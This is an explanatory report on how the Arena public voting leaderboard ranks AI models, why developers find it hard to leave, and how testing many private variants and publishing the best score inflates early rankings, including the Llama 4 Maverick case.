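# Why AI developers cannot walk away from a dominant public leaderboard

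## How a public voting site ranks AI models

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by its users' votes. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site uses these votes to score each model and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. The main leaderboard, for written conversation, covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes when Arena (2026) updated it on 22 November 2026. The developers of those models include Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Consumers, investors and technology companies treat such rankings as a credible sign of quality, according to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers can exploit them.

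A developer that dislikes this contest is free to leave it, but may be worse off if it leaves while its competitors stay. That depends partly on how the site converts votes into scores and how small the gaps between ranks are.

The site began as a PhD research experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders collected their first votes in April 2023 and published the first ranking in May, under the name Chatbot Arena. At that point they had one week of data and about 4,700 votes. The site was then one of several projects of LMSys, a research collective that had also produced the open-source chatbot Vicuna. The group gave the ranking its own website in September 2024 (LMSys, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The team turned the project into a company in 2025 (Maginative, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*), and the company shortened its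 name from LMArena to Arena on 28 January 2026. By then it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, according to Arena. It makes money by selling evaluations, including to the developers it ranks.

### One battle

Suppose a visitor wants help wording a letter to a landlord. She types the request, and the site sends it to two models drawn from its pool. The answers appear side by side without the models' names. She can vote for either one, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models before deciding. The site reveals the names only after she votes, and it draws a new pair for her next comparison.

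The site also lets people chat with models they have chosen by name, but only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. This prevents visitors from simply voting for a favourite brand. A model could still reveal its identity by mentioning its maker. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper on their method, describes a keyword filter that removes conversations containing words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI".

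Visitors bring new questions every day, and there is no marking scheme. The founders wanted it that way because the questions in a fixed exam can leak into the material on which developers train their models. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The average conversation lasted only 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single exchange. Chiang and colleagues compared a sample of votes with experts' judgements and found good agreement. That is only partly reassuring, because a voter can prefer an answer that is incorrect.

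### From votes to scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, points out that scoring models by the share of battles they win ignores the strength of their opponents. A model that met mostly weak opponents would look better than it is.

Arena first ranked models with the Elo system from chess, in which the winner of each game gains points and the loser drops them, with larger changes after an upset. Elo gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but most AI models stay the same after release, so the order of their battles should not matter. In December 2023 Arena therefore moved to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that calculates ratings from all the battles together.

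The model assigns every competitor i a single number, its strength R_i. The probability that i beats j is then

P(i beats j) = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

Here exp is the exponential function. Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and only the difference in strength affects a model's chance of winning. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The calculation also gives less weight to pairings the site showed more often.

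The Bradley-Terry method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. Bradley-Terry multiplies them, so it predicts that A will beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

This method assumes that models can be ranked on a single scale and that their strength doesn't change. But voters differ in taste, and a developer may alter a model without changing its name. When Arena separated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which surprised the site's staff. Chiang and colleagues accept that the single-scale assumption may not hold exactly, and they calculate margins of error with a method that remains valid when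 it fails.

The strengths themselves are small decimals, so Arena stretches them onto the scale familiar from chess. The blog tutorial *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reprints the code, which sets the scale at 400 and the base at 10. In practice the Arena score is R multiplied by 400/ln 10 (about 174), plus a constant that only fixes where the scale starts. In terms of scores S, the formula becomes

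P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(S_i − S_j)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or ten wins in every eleven battles. Gaps near the top of the table are much smaller. Hays and colleagues noted that in March 2026 the first-ranked model won 58% of its battles against the model in 20th place. Dividing 0.58 by 0.42 gives odds of 1.38. The base-10 logarithm of 1.38 is 0.14, and multiplying that by 400 gives a gap of about 56 points between first and 20th place.

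The top ten models are closer still. In the week of 31 August to 6 September 2026, their scores ranged from 1,507 points down to 1,492, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. By the formula, a 15-point gap means that a user would prefer the first model to the tenth in about 52 of every 100 comparisons, on average. Users would probably not notice that difference in daily use.

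### The margin of error

Every score comes from a limited sample of votes, so it would be slightly different if other visitors had voted or the same visitors had seen different pairs. Arena therefore publishes a confidence interval with each score, such as 1,527 ± 10. At the usual 95% level, 95 out of 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true score, which is the score the model would get from an unlimited number of votes.

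The width of the range depends mostly on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half its battles, the usual formula for the margin on its win rate is 98 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of votes, so halving the margin takes four times as many votes. Near the middle of the scale, one percentage point corresponds to about seven Arena points, so the margin on the score is roughly 680 divided by the same square root. With 4,255 votes, the margin is about 10 points. With 1,000 votes, the fewest on which Arena will list a model, it is about 22 points, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place in early September.

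The top of the table for 23 to 29 November 2026, as IT之家 published it, is an example. The word in brackets after each model's name is the effort setting it ran at.

| Place | Model | Developer | Arena score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1,520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1,512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
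| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1,512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 ± 8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 ± 5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

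The leader's score range is 1,517 to 1,537, and the runner-up's is 1,515 to 1,525. Because the ranges overlap, the votes do not show which model is better. Different models had held seventh and eighth place the previous week, and the gap between the two places was one point, equivalent to one extra win in about 700 battles.

Since November 2025, Arena has shown this uncertainty by giving each model a "rank spread" next to its plain rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals whose ranges lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of rivals whose ranges reach above the bottom of its own. Using the rounded figures in the table, Gemini 4 Carbon has a spread from first to fourth, while Claude Fable 5.2, in eighth place, could be as high as third. But the same change also gave every model a plain rank with no ties, and a plain rank fits into a headline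 much more easily than a spread.

The votes reliably separate a leading model from one twenty places down. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, stood 22nd that week at 1,488 ± 4, a range far below the leader's. But the votes often cannot determine the order of the leading models, where developers compete for first place. Scores there are so close that a few points, whether from luck or real improvement, can move a model several places.

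### Public models and code names

Arena ranks only models that the public can use. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model qualifies if anyone can download it, reach it through a public programming interface, or use it in a service such as ChatGPT. Early releases on Arena itself can also qualify, under conditions. The site adds the model to its battles and publishes its score once the score has settled. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not pause or stop the test, so a developer cannot back out if the early votes look bad.

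Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names, an arrangement known as private testing. Arena collects votes on such a model in ordinary battles, gives the result to the developer, and takes the model off the site. The developer can withdraw it at any point. Arena publishes the result only if the developer later releases the model. The score then goes on the public table, marked "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in.

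The site's policy guarantees that at least one model in every battle is public and that at least 20% of battles involve only public models, so tests of unreleased models can take up as many as 80% of battles. Developers may also test several variants of a model before choosing one to release, and Singh and colleagues showed that this freedom can be abused.

### What a collective action problem is

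In a collective action problem, each party acts in its own interest and helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. In a crowded restaurant, for example, people at each table raise their voices to hear one another, the room gets louder, and soon everybody is shouting and hearing no better than before. They would all prefer a quiet room, but if only one table lowers its voice, the room stays loud and the people at that table can no longer follow their own conversation. The noise will drop only if many tables go quiet at about the same time or the owner does something about the room.

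Nobody in the restaurant is being foolish or malicious, and telling one table about the noise would not help, since its guests can already hear it. Everyone would be better off if all the tables spoke more quietly, but any table that does so alone is worse off. If some guests liked the noise, this would be an ordinary conflict of interest. And if a table could speak quietly without losing anything, its guests could simply do so. The term applies to the developers on Arena only if both conditions hold, and the second depends on how much a developer loses when its name is missing from the leaderboard.

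## What makes one leaderboard hard to do without

A dominant leaderboard is a ranking that audiences consult by default, so a developer cannot replace its effect on reputation by scoring well elsewhere. A developer loses little by leaving a leaderboard if people who don't find its model there will look it up somewhere else. Arena is dominant to the extent that people won't look elsewhere.

A leaderboard can have many visitors and still not fit that definition. If a model is missing from Arena but comes first on another respected ranking, and customers, investors and reporters think as highly of it as they would have with a good Arena score, then Arena isn't dominant for them. Dominance can also vary by audience, since a ranking may be indispensable for reaching newspaper readers but irrelevant to a bank's software department.

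A popular benchmark is easier to do without than a leaderboard like Arena. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, used to appear regularly in launch announcements. But developers could run the exam themselves, and one whose model scored badly could quote a different exam. A developer can't produce an Arena score by itself, because the score comes from other people's votes.

Arena is also not a technical standard like USB, which a charger must follow to fit the socket. A model works just as well in any app whether or not it has an Arena score. Arena's home page is titled "The Official AI Ranking", but that is the company's description of itself.

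In this report, dominance is about what people read, so a leaderboard could be dominant without selling anything. In competition law, dominance means power over a market, which roughly means that a firm can raise its prices or ignore its customers' wishes without losing much business to rivals. A regulator would first have to define the market, and if it chose paid evaluation of AI models, it would find plenty of firms competing with Arena.

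### Where the dominance comes from

Many visitors come to Arena to try models that nobody else has. Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the site's community enjoys trying new models before their release. Developers supply those models because the voters are there. Each group attracts the other, which economists call a two-sided network effect. Monthly visitors rose from 5 million to 10 million between January and June 2026, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm.

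A leaderboard with many voters saves developers time. Reaching a margin of 10 points takes more than 4,000 votes, so a site with a tenth of Arena's voters would need ten times as long. A developer two weeks from a launch can't wait that long.

This advantage hasn't kept every newcomer out. Yupp, a site that rewarded people for comparing models, opened in June 2025. It aimed to become the "default evaluation layer" for AI, as one of its backers, a16z crypto, put it in *Investing in Yupp*. The site drew 1.3 million users but had closed by March 2026. The start-up newsletter Failory concluded that developers found Yupp's data useful but could manage without it. Yupp's chief executive, quoted by Infinity Compliance, blamed the closure on the industry's move to agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

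Design Arena opened a month after Yupp, with eight models and about 3,000 users. By August 2026 it had about 5.3 million users, according to Sacra. Its visitors compare websites, games, logos and other things that models have made, so it isn't another general chat ranking. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that a new leaderboard can attract users more easily by comparing something new than by repeating Arena's general chat ranking.

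People who consult leaderboards have their own reason to stay with a single one. A reporter wants a ranking that editors and readers will recognise, and an investor wants one that colleagues have heard of. A more accurate ranking that nobody knows would serve them worse. A leaderboard can therefore stay dominant without anyone trusting it, as long as people expect others to look at it.

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers. The participants doubted leaderboards, and most knew that developers can game them, but they still used rankings as a rough guide to which models were worth trying. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that leaderboards are valuable more as shared reference points than for their accuracy.

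Their own tallies make the finding look weaker. Only three of the eight interviewees described using a leaderboard to narrow their choice, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. All eight preferred rankings by human vote to fixed exams. But the interviewers had shown them a chart of the two types, so some were probably forming an opinion on the spot.

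Arena's old votes also make it hard to do without. Models that have spent months on the site have tens of thousands of votes each, enough to fix their scores to within a few points. A few thousand votes in battles against these models are then enough to place a new one on the same scale as hundreds of others. People can also track progress, because the scale goes back to 2023. The venture investor Tunguz, for instance, noted that the top score had risen from 1,287 to 1,339 in four months. By the Arena formula, the later leader would win about 57% of its battles against the earlier one.

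A rival can't combine this record with its own votes, because those would come from different people asking different questions. IT之家 warns its readers against comparing scores even between Arena's own leaderboards. Building a new record of current models is easier. Design Arena considers a rating reliable after about 200 comparisons, although on Arena's scale so few votes would leave a margin of error of roughly 48 points, far too wide to rank the leading models. But a newcomer can't collect votes on the many 2023 models that their developers have since switched off.

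Finally, developers want to know what people like and dislike about their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena has sold such analysis, based on its users' votes, since September 2025. This looks like the weakest source of dominance, since developers can now buy human opinion from several firms. Scale AI and Surge AI sell the judgements of paid evaluators. Sacra estimates that Design Arena, whose main customers are also AI developers, was earning at a rate of $60 million a year by July 2026. Only Arena can sell the opinion of the people who will decide a model's Arena score, but a developer needs that only if the score already matters.

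### Does rank bring customers or money?

There is plenty of evidence that people cite Arena. Evidence that its rankings change what they buy or fund is much thinner.

The press often treats first place as a championship title. In July 2026, when Anthropic held the top five places, Elmarhar (2026) wrote in the Moroccan newspaper *La Nouvelle Tribune* that one company was dominating almost everyone else, in an article titled *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King*. The same month, IT之家 ran a headline about Kimi K3 entering the top ten for the first time. Its weekly reports are more careful than most, explaining that the scores reflect users' preferences, not ability, and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties.

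Banks also use the ranking. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank, relies on Arena data to tell the history of the AI race, including when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2024. The bank also warns that the gap between first and tenth place is often statistically insignificant. It uses the ranking despite this caveat, which is what one would expect if Arena's value lies in being a common reference point.

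In 2025 Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, ran monthly markets on which company had the best AI model and settled them by Arena's text leaderboard. Such a market needs a public number that both sides will accept on a fixed date, which Arena provided. The bets gave some people a financial interest in the ranking, but they don't show that buyers of AI care about it.

Stronger claims tend to have little evidence behind them. Willison wrote in April 2025 that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores, but he gave no source for the figure. Hays and colleagues say that consumers, investors and technology companies take the rankings seriously, citing two news stories and a post by the Chinese company Alibaba about the rank of its Qwen2.5-Max model. The post shows that companies think a good rank is worth advertising, but not how many customers the advertising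 wins.

The most striking case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer little known in the West until January 2025, when its R1 model helped set off a steep fall in American technology shares. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites a news story headlined "Before DeepSeek blew up, Chatbot Arena announced its arrival". Arena did give the unfamiliar company an early place beside famous ones. But DeepSeek had also let anyone download its model, reported a very low training cost and released a free app that topped Apple's download chart. Any of these could have made it famous without a leaderboard.

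Synopticon Research's unsigned analysis *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) comes closest to measuring the commercial effect of benchmark records. It covers 392 records that models set on 46 benchmarks between February 2023 and March 2026. Synopticon compared each developer's share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to hundreds of models, in the eight weeks before a record and the four weeks after. Anthropic's share rose by 49% on average and OpenAI's by 17%, although OpenAI's median change was slightly negative. Google's average rise of 4% could have been chance. Stock prices rose after records by Google and Meta and fell after Microsoft's.

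These numbers are weak evidence here. The records were on other benchmarks, so the analysis doesn't test Arena rank. Synopticon also acknowledges that launches come with marketing and new prices, and a better model would attract users even if nobody published a score. One launch may also have been counted four times, since all four of Microsoft's records are listed with exactly the same share-price change.

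A model with a mediocre rank can still be widely used. In April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood 20th on Arena, yet Willison pointed out that it was the most used model on OpenRouter that month. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, lists it among models with very high use despite a premium price. One very large customer can distort OpenRouter's figures, and its customers are mostly people building software, but a mediocre rank didn't stop Anthropic from selling to them. The case is less informative about a model with no rank, especially one from an unknown company.

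Broader market data are consistent with rankings influencing buyers, but don't show that they do. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied use through OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. They found that the leading models changed often and that none led in every kind of work, which suggests that buyers look beyond a single overall score. But most firms concentrated their use on one model, so being that model is valuable. According to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), new models gain users quickly and level off within weeks. If rank affects sales, it probably does so in those first weeks.

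Nobody seems to have directly measured how a model's rank affects the number of users it gains, but this could be measured using Arena's margins of error. When two models have nearly equal scores, luck largely decides which ranks higher. A researcher could collect many such pairs and check whether the higher-ranked models went on to gain more users. Any consistent difference would be due to rank, since the models in each pair were about equally good.

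### Arena and its rivals in late 2026

Arena is the best-known ranking of chat models, but developers and their customers now have several other sources. Artificial Analysis runs models through fixed tests and reports their price and speed beside the results. Sacra's *Artificial Analysis challenges Arena mindshare* describes it as the closest substitute for Arena for teams choosing a model to build into a product. Scale AI publishes leaderboards for tests whose questions it keeps private. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

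| Evaluator | Main audience | What it measures | Who cites or uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | The public, reporters, investors | Which answer visitors prefer; more recently, work by agents | Newspapers, banks, developers announcing models |
| Artificial Analysis | Teams choosing a model for a product | Fixed tests, price and speed | Software companies, developers, technology press |
| Design Arena | People making websites, apps and images | Which finished product visitors prefer | Mainly AI developers, who pay for private tests |
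| Scale AI | Developers and large companies | Difficult private tests and experts' judgements | Developers and researchers |
| METR | Researchers, developers, policymakers | Length of task a model can complete alone | AI safety researchers and forecasters |

The evaluators don't always agree on which model is ahead. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first overall, while Arena ranked it eighth. Noise in the votes alone doesn't explain the difference, because Fable 5.2's range on Arena lay entirely below that of the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic and Google could each truthfully advertise first place, which weakens Arena's influence on anyone who reads both rankings.

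Business buyers need Arena least. A company that wants to summarise insurance claims learns more from testing models on its own claims than from strangers' votes. It might still use Arena to choose five models to test, but even then a model's price could matter as much as its rank. Seven of the eight researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed wanted leaderboards to show cost.

Arena remains the default for people who want to know quickly which chatbot is best, including much of the general press, casual users and investors who follow AI from outside the industry. No rival has a comparable record going back to 2023. For these readers, Arena nearly meets the definition of a dominant leaderboard, but the evidence is only that they habitually cite it. Nobody has tested how they treat a good model that is missing from it. Arena doesn't meet the definition for companies buying AI for a specific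 job, or for specialists who want to know about design, long tasks or safety. How much a developer risks by leaving therefore depends heavily on which of these groups it needs to impress.

Arena is moving beyond chat votes. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), it released an Alignment Index in October 2026, when investors valued the company at $3.1 billion. The index is meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. Arena also ranks agents by how reliably they use tools and finish the tasks that visitors give them. By 13 August, its agent leaderboard covered 49 models and almost 1.8 million sessions and showed the cost of each task (Arena, 2026). Arena can't get those scores from its three years of votes on chat answers, so its main head starts in ranking agents are its name and its 10 million monthly visitors.

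## Testing many versions in private and publishing the best

A developer that wants a higher place on Arena can build a better model, or it can enter several variants under code names and release the one that scores highest in the votes. Arena then publishes that variant's score, and outsiders don't learn how the others did. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues investigated which developers did this and how much they gained.

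The audit was published in April 2025 and later presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It combines records of about 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena disputed most of its claims about private testing. Much of the argument arose because the variant with the highest of several scores may really be better, or may have been lucky with its voters.

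Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose own models Arena ranks. The audit began because Cohere's staff thought Arena was showing their Aya Expanse model in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. When they asked Arena about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing several variants at once. They disclose all of this in the paper. Cohere still has something to gain from showing that a ranking led by its competitors is unfair, but anyone can check the main claims with some arithmetic or against Arena's reply.

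### Tracing the code names

The records that Arena releases leave out private models, so Singh and colleagues could not use the 2 million battles to study private testing. Instead, between January and March 2025, they ran a program that collected 5,864 battles on Arena, about 150 a day. In each battle, the program asked both models who they were. It then asked a question that any two models would answer alike, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model names itself, so the program should not have affected the scores.

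If a model's answers repeatedly named the same developer, the auditors assigned it to that developer. They matched 64 code-named models and failed to identify another 14, which had names like "pineapple" and "dry_goods". On the main leaderboard, 27 of the models were Meta's, ten were Google's, seven were Amazon's and one belonged to the start-up Reka. In about 500 more battles on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, the auditors found another 16 Meta variants, for a total of 43. Meta was then preparing to release its Llama 4 models, so it was probably testing more variants than usual.

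None of the identified variants came from a university. None came from Anthropic or DeepSeek either, although both had recent models on the site.

A model's answers about who made it are not always reliable. Some code-named models whose answers identified them as ChatGPT were experiments by Arena's staff. Llama is a particular problem, because other companies can download it, build on it and end up with a model whose answers still say Meta trained it. The evidence is also much better for some variants than for others. Answers from "kronus" named Meta 73 times, while answers from seven models called "unicorn-engine" named it only 18 times in total. But if all seven belonged to someone else, Meta would still have had 20 variants on the main leaderboard, twice as many as Google. Arena did not contest the count in its point-by-point reply.

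The sample probably missed some variants too. Arena said it had helped test nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, but the auditors' program found six. Cohere may have submitted some of the others after March, when the program stopped.

Singh and colleagues also suspect that the practice began before the period their sample covers. On 14 November 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on Arena. OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it the next day with a different experimental version. A company can't develop a new leading model in a week, so Google must have had more than one version ready. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many versions Google tested or whether it chose between them by their Arena scores.

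### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,300. Because the votes are noisy, each copy's measured score differs from 1,300. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is about half the margin that Arena prints next to a score. In this example it is 10 points, which corresponds to a margin of 20 points and about 1,200 votes.

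Each copy will score 1,300 on average, but the developer publishes only the higher of the two scores. That score equals the midpoint between the two plus half the gap between them. The midpoint averages 1,300, and with a standard error of 10, the gap averages about 11 points. Measuring the same model twice therefore raises the average published score by about six points, to about 1,306.

With more copies, the error grows. The best score can fall below the true one only if every copy is unlucky, which happens one time in four with two copies and about one time in 1,000 with ten. This upward error is called selection bias. Its average size is

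expected excess = standard error × c(N)

where c(N) depends only on the number of copies. It is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The table gives the result in Arena points for three different numbers of votes. It assumes that the copies' errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve.

| Identical variants tested | 1,200 votes each (standard error 10) | 2,000 votes each (standard error 7.8) | 3,000 votes each (standard error 6.3) |
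|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The first few extra copies add the most points. In the first column, going from one copy to ten adds 15 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds only two.

The two sides' estimates are close on this narrow question. In a simulation based on real data, Arena found a gain of about 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, compared with 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 in an appendix by multiplying the standard error by √(2 ln N). This shortcut always overestimates the gain somewhat. The difference between 11 and 14 may be partly due to ties, which make real scores a little less noisy than the standard formula assumes.

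Arena's staff called the differences negligible in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. Eleven points is a small difference in quality, since it raises a model's chance of winning a battle from 50% to less than 52%, but it can move a model several places in the rankings. In the table for late November 2026, an extra 11 points would have lifted the tenth-placed model level with the third.

Other work also suggests that small changes in the votes can reorder the top places. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing a very small share of the votes, chosen because they mattered most to the ranking, was enough to change the order at the top. This was a deliberate search for the worst case, so losing the same share of votes at random would affect the ranking less.

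### A lucky variant or a better one

By the end of development, developers usually have several candidate models that they trained with different settings and that differ in quality. Picking the highest scorer favours both variants that voters really prefer and variants that scored well by luck.

Suppose ten variants have true scores spread around 1,300 with a standard deviation of 20 points, and Arena measures each one with a standard error of 10. The measured scores vary for both reasons, so their standard deviation is √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points. The best measured score will average about 1,334. The true score of that variant will average about 1,327, so roughly 27 of the 34 extra points are real and seven come from measurement error.

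That is less than the 15 points that luck adds for ten identical copies in the table. When the variants differ in quality, the one with the highest score is usually the best. A developer testing varied candidates can therefore gain more places than one testing identical copies, while publishing a more accurate score.

Most of the dispute was about a simulation in which Singh and colleagues combined the two effects. Arena, responding to a claimed gain of around 100 points, objected that they had drawn scores from a bell curve around 1,200 with an arbitrarily chosen width, and that this width determined the result. The technical note adds that they had confused choosing a better variant with random error, and that helping developers find their best model "is part of a benchmark's job".

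Arena is right about the simulation. In the May 2025 revision of their paper, Singh and colleagues treat identical and different variants separately and put the gain from 20 different variants at about 50 points. But a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for only ten. For a developer to gain that much from ten variants, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is more than the gap between first and 20th place in March 2026. The 50-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 27, which is easier to believe, but nobody has measured how much a developer's candidates usually differ.

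The revised paper also calls the whole gain "selection bias" and warns that this bias will persist no matter how many votes come in. The part that remains after unlimited votes is the real difference between the chosen variant and the average one, so it isn't an error in the score.

A score can be correct even when the contest was unequal. Singh and colleagues simulated two developers, one with slightly weaker models on average. The weaker developer tested several variants and published the best, while the stronger one submitted a single model without knowing how voters would receive it. The weaker developer ranked higher. Arena could answer that the weaker developer's variant was the better of the two models on offer, and that users benefited. But the stronger developer may have had an even better model that it never tested. The ranking would then partly reflect which company had tested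 more on Arena before launch.

### Two tests on the live site

The auditors couldn't see the private scores of Meta or Google, so they ran tests with Cohere's own models. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 (margin of +19/−23) and the other 1,052 (+21/−22). Four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard.

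Arena replied that the margins overlap, so the test gave no evidence of a real difference. (It reported slightly different figures, 1,069 and 1,054.) It also complained that the auditors had left out the margins, which the revised paper includes. The models were identical, so the overlap was expected and nothing had gone wrong with Arena's scoring. With margins this wide, two identical models will be about 12 points apart on average, and at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

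But Arena's defence doesn't remove the problem, because a developer that is free to choose would publish the 1,069. The margin beside that score would reflect only the ordinary uncertainty of one measurement, so readers could not learn from it that the developer had made two and discarded the lower one.

The margins also suggest that each copy had received only about 1,000 votes. Arena assumed at least 3,000 votes per model in its technical note, so its estimate of 11 points may be too low for some private tests. Having fewer votes barely changes the estimate with two copies but raises it by several points with dozens.

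For their other test, the auditors used two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had reached Cohere's final round of selection, and each did slightly better on different benchmarks. One scored 1,097 (+29/−25) and the other 1,059 (+18/−23), with nine models ranked between them. If the variants had been equally good, a gap of 38 points or more would have appeared only about 3% of the time. Voters therefore probably preferred the first, but it is uncertain by how much.

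This pair is closer to what developers do in practice, and it shows why they would want the tests. Cohere's internal measures had not clearly separated the two finalists, but Arena's voters ranked one ten places above the other. However, a single pair is consistent with both the spread behind the 50-point simulation and a much smaller one.

When Singh, Nan and colleagues presented the audit at NeurIPS, they kept both live tests and the comparison between two simulated developers.

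### How quickly the error fades

Arena's best argument is that a lucky score doesn't last. A released model keeps collecting votes from people who know nothing about the private test. These votes are as likely to be too harsh as too generous, so they gradually dilute the lucky ones from the test.

The excess shrinks as votes cast before release become a smaller share of the total. Suppose a developer tested 27 identical variants with 2,000 votes each and released the winner. At that time Arena published the score of a model tested before release once it had 2,000 votes, including those from testing, so the first published score would be about 16 points too high on average. The excess would fall to eight points at 4,000 total votes and to two points at 16,000. Arena shows the strongest models more often than others, so a leading model collects votes quickly.

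Private testing hardly matters to a historian of AI models, because early luck has little remaining effect on the scores of models that have been on the leaderboard for a long time.

A developer's marketing department will care more about the first few days than the weeks that follow. The error in an Arena score is largest then, when the developer announces its model and reporters write about the new leader. If rank affects sales mainly in the first weeks, a score that becomes accurate a month after launch may be too late to correct the first impression. Arena accepted that early scores needed a warning and promised to mark some of them as provisional.

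### Who was allowed to test

Singh and colleagues accuse Arena of letting a few preferred developers test many variants under an unstated policy. Arena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, more than a year before the audit. It said that any developer could submit as many public and private variants as it wanted, provided Arena had the capacity, and that larger developers submitted more because they built more. Arena added that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

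In the same reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that all developers could test multiple variants before release. Apparently its existing policy had not made this clear. Cohere had been submitting models since March 2024, and its staff say they learned of the practice only by asking. A developer that paid less attention to Arena could easily have missed it.

The comparison with Cohere also gives Arena only limited support. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never tested a private variant before the audit, and it submitted its variants in early 2025 to measure how much such tests helped. Those submissions show that Arena accepted private tests from a developer that asked, but not that other developers knew they could ask.

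However, the evidence does not fully support the charge of favouritism. The auditors know which developers tested variants, but they name none that applied and was refused. The pattern they found would look much the same if Arena had approved every request and only the large companies had asked. Large companies also have more models to choose from, while a university group that can afford to train only one gains little from permission to test 27.

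### The case of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Ahmad Al-Dahle, the company's head of generative AI, praised the cost and performance of its Maverick model. He cited an "experimental chat version" that had scored 1,417 on Arena, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The version of Maverick that anyone could download was not the one that had earned the score. Several users soon reported that Maverick did much worse elsewhere than its Arena ranking had led them to expect, even with Meta's recommended instructions, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

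On 8 April Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the questions, answers and votes. The model's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Arena's style control setting statistically adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting. With it on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth.

Arena blamed Meta in mild terms, saying in the statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have stated plainly that it had tuned this version to appeal to human voters. Arena also said it would tighten its policies and add the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

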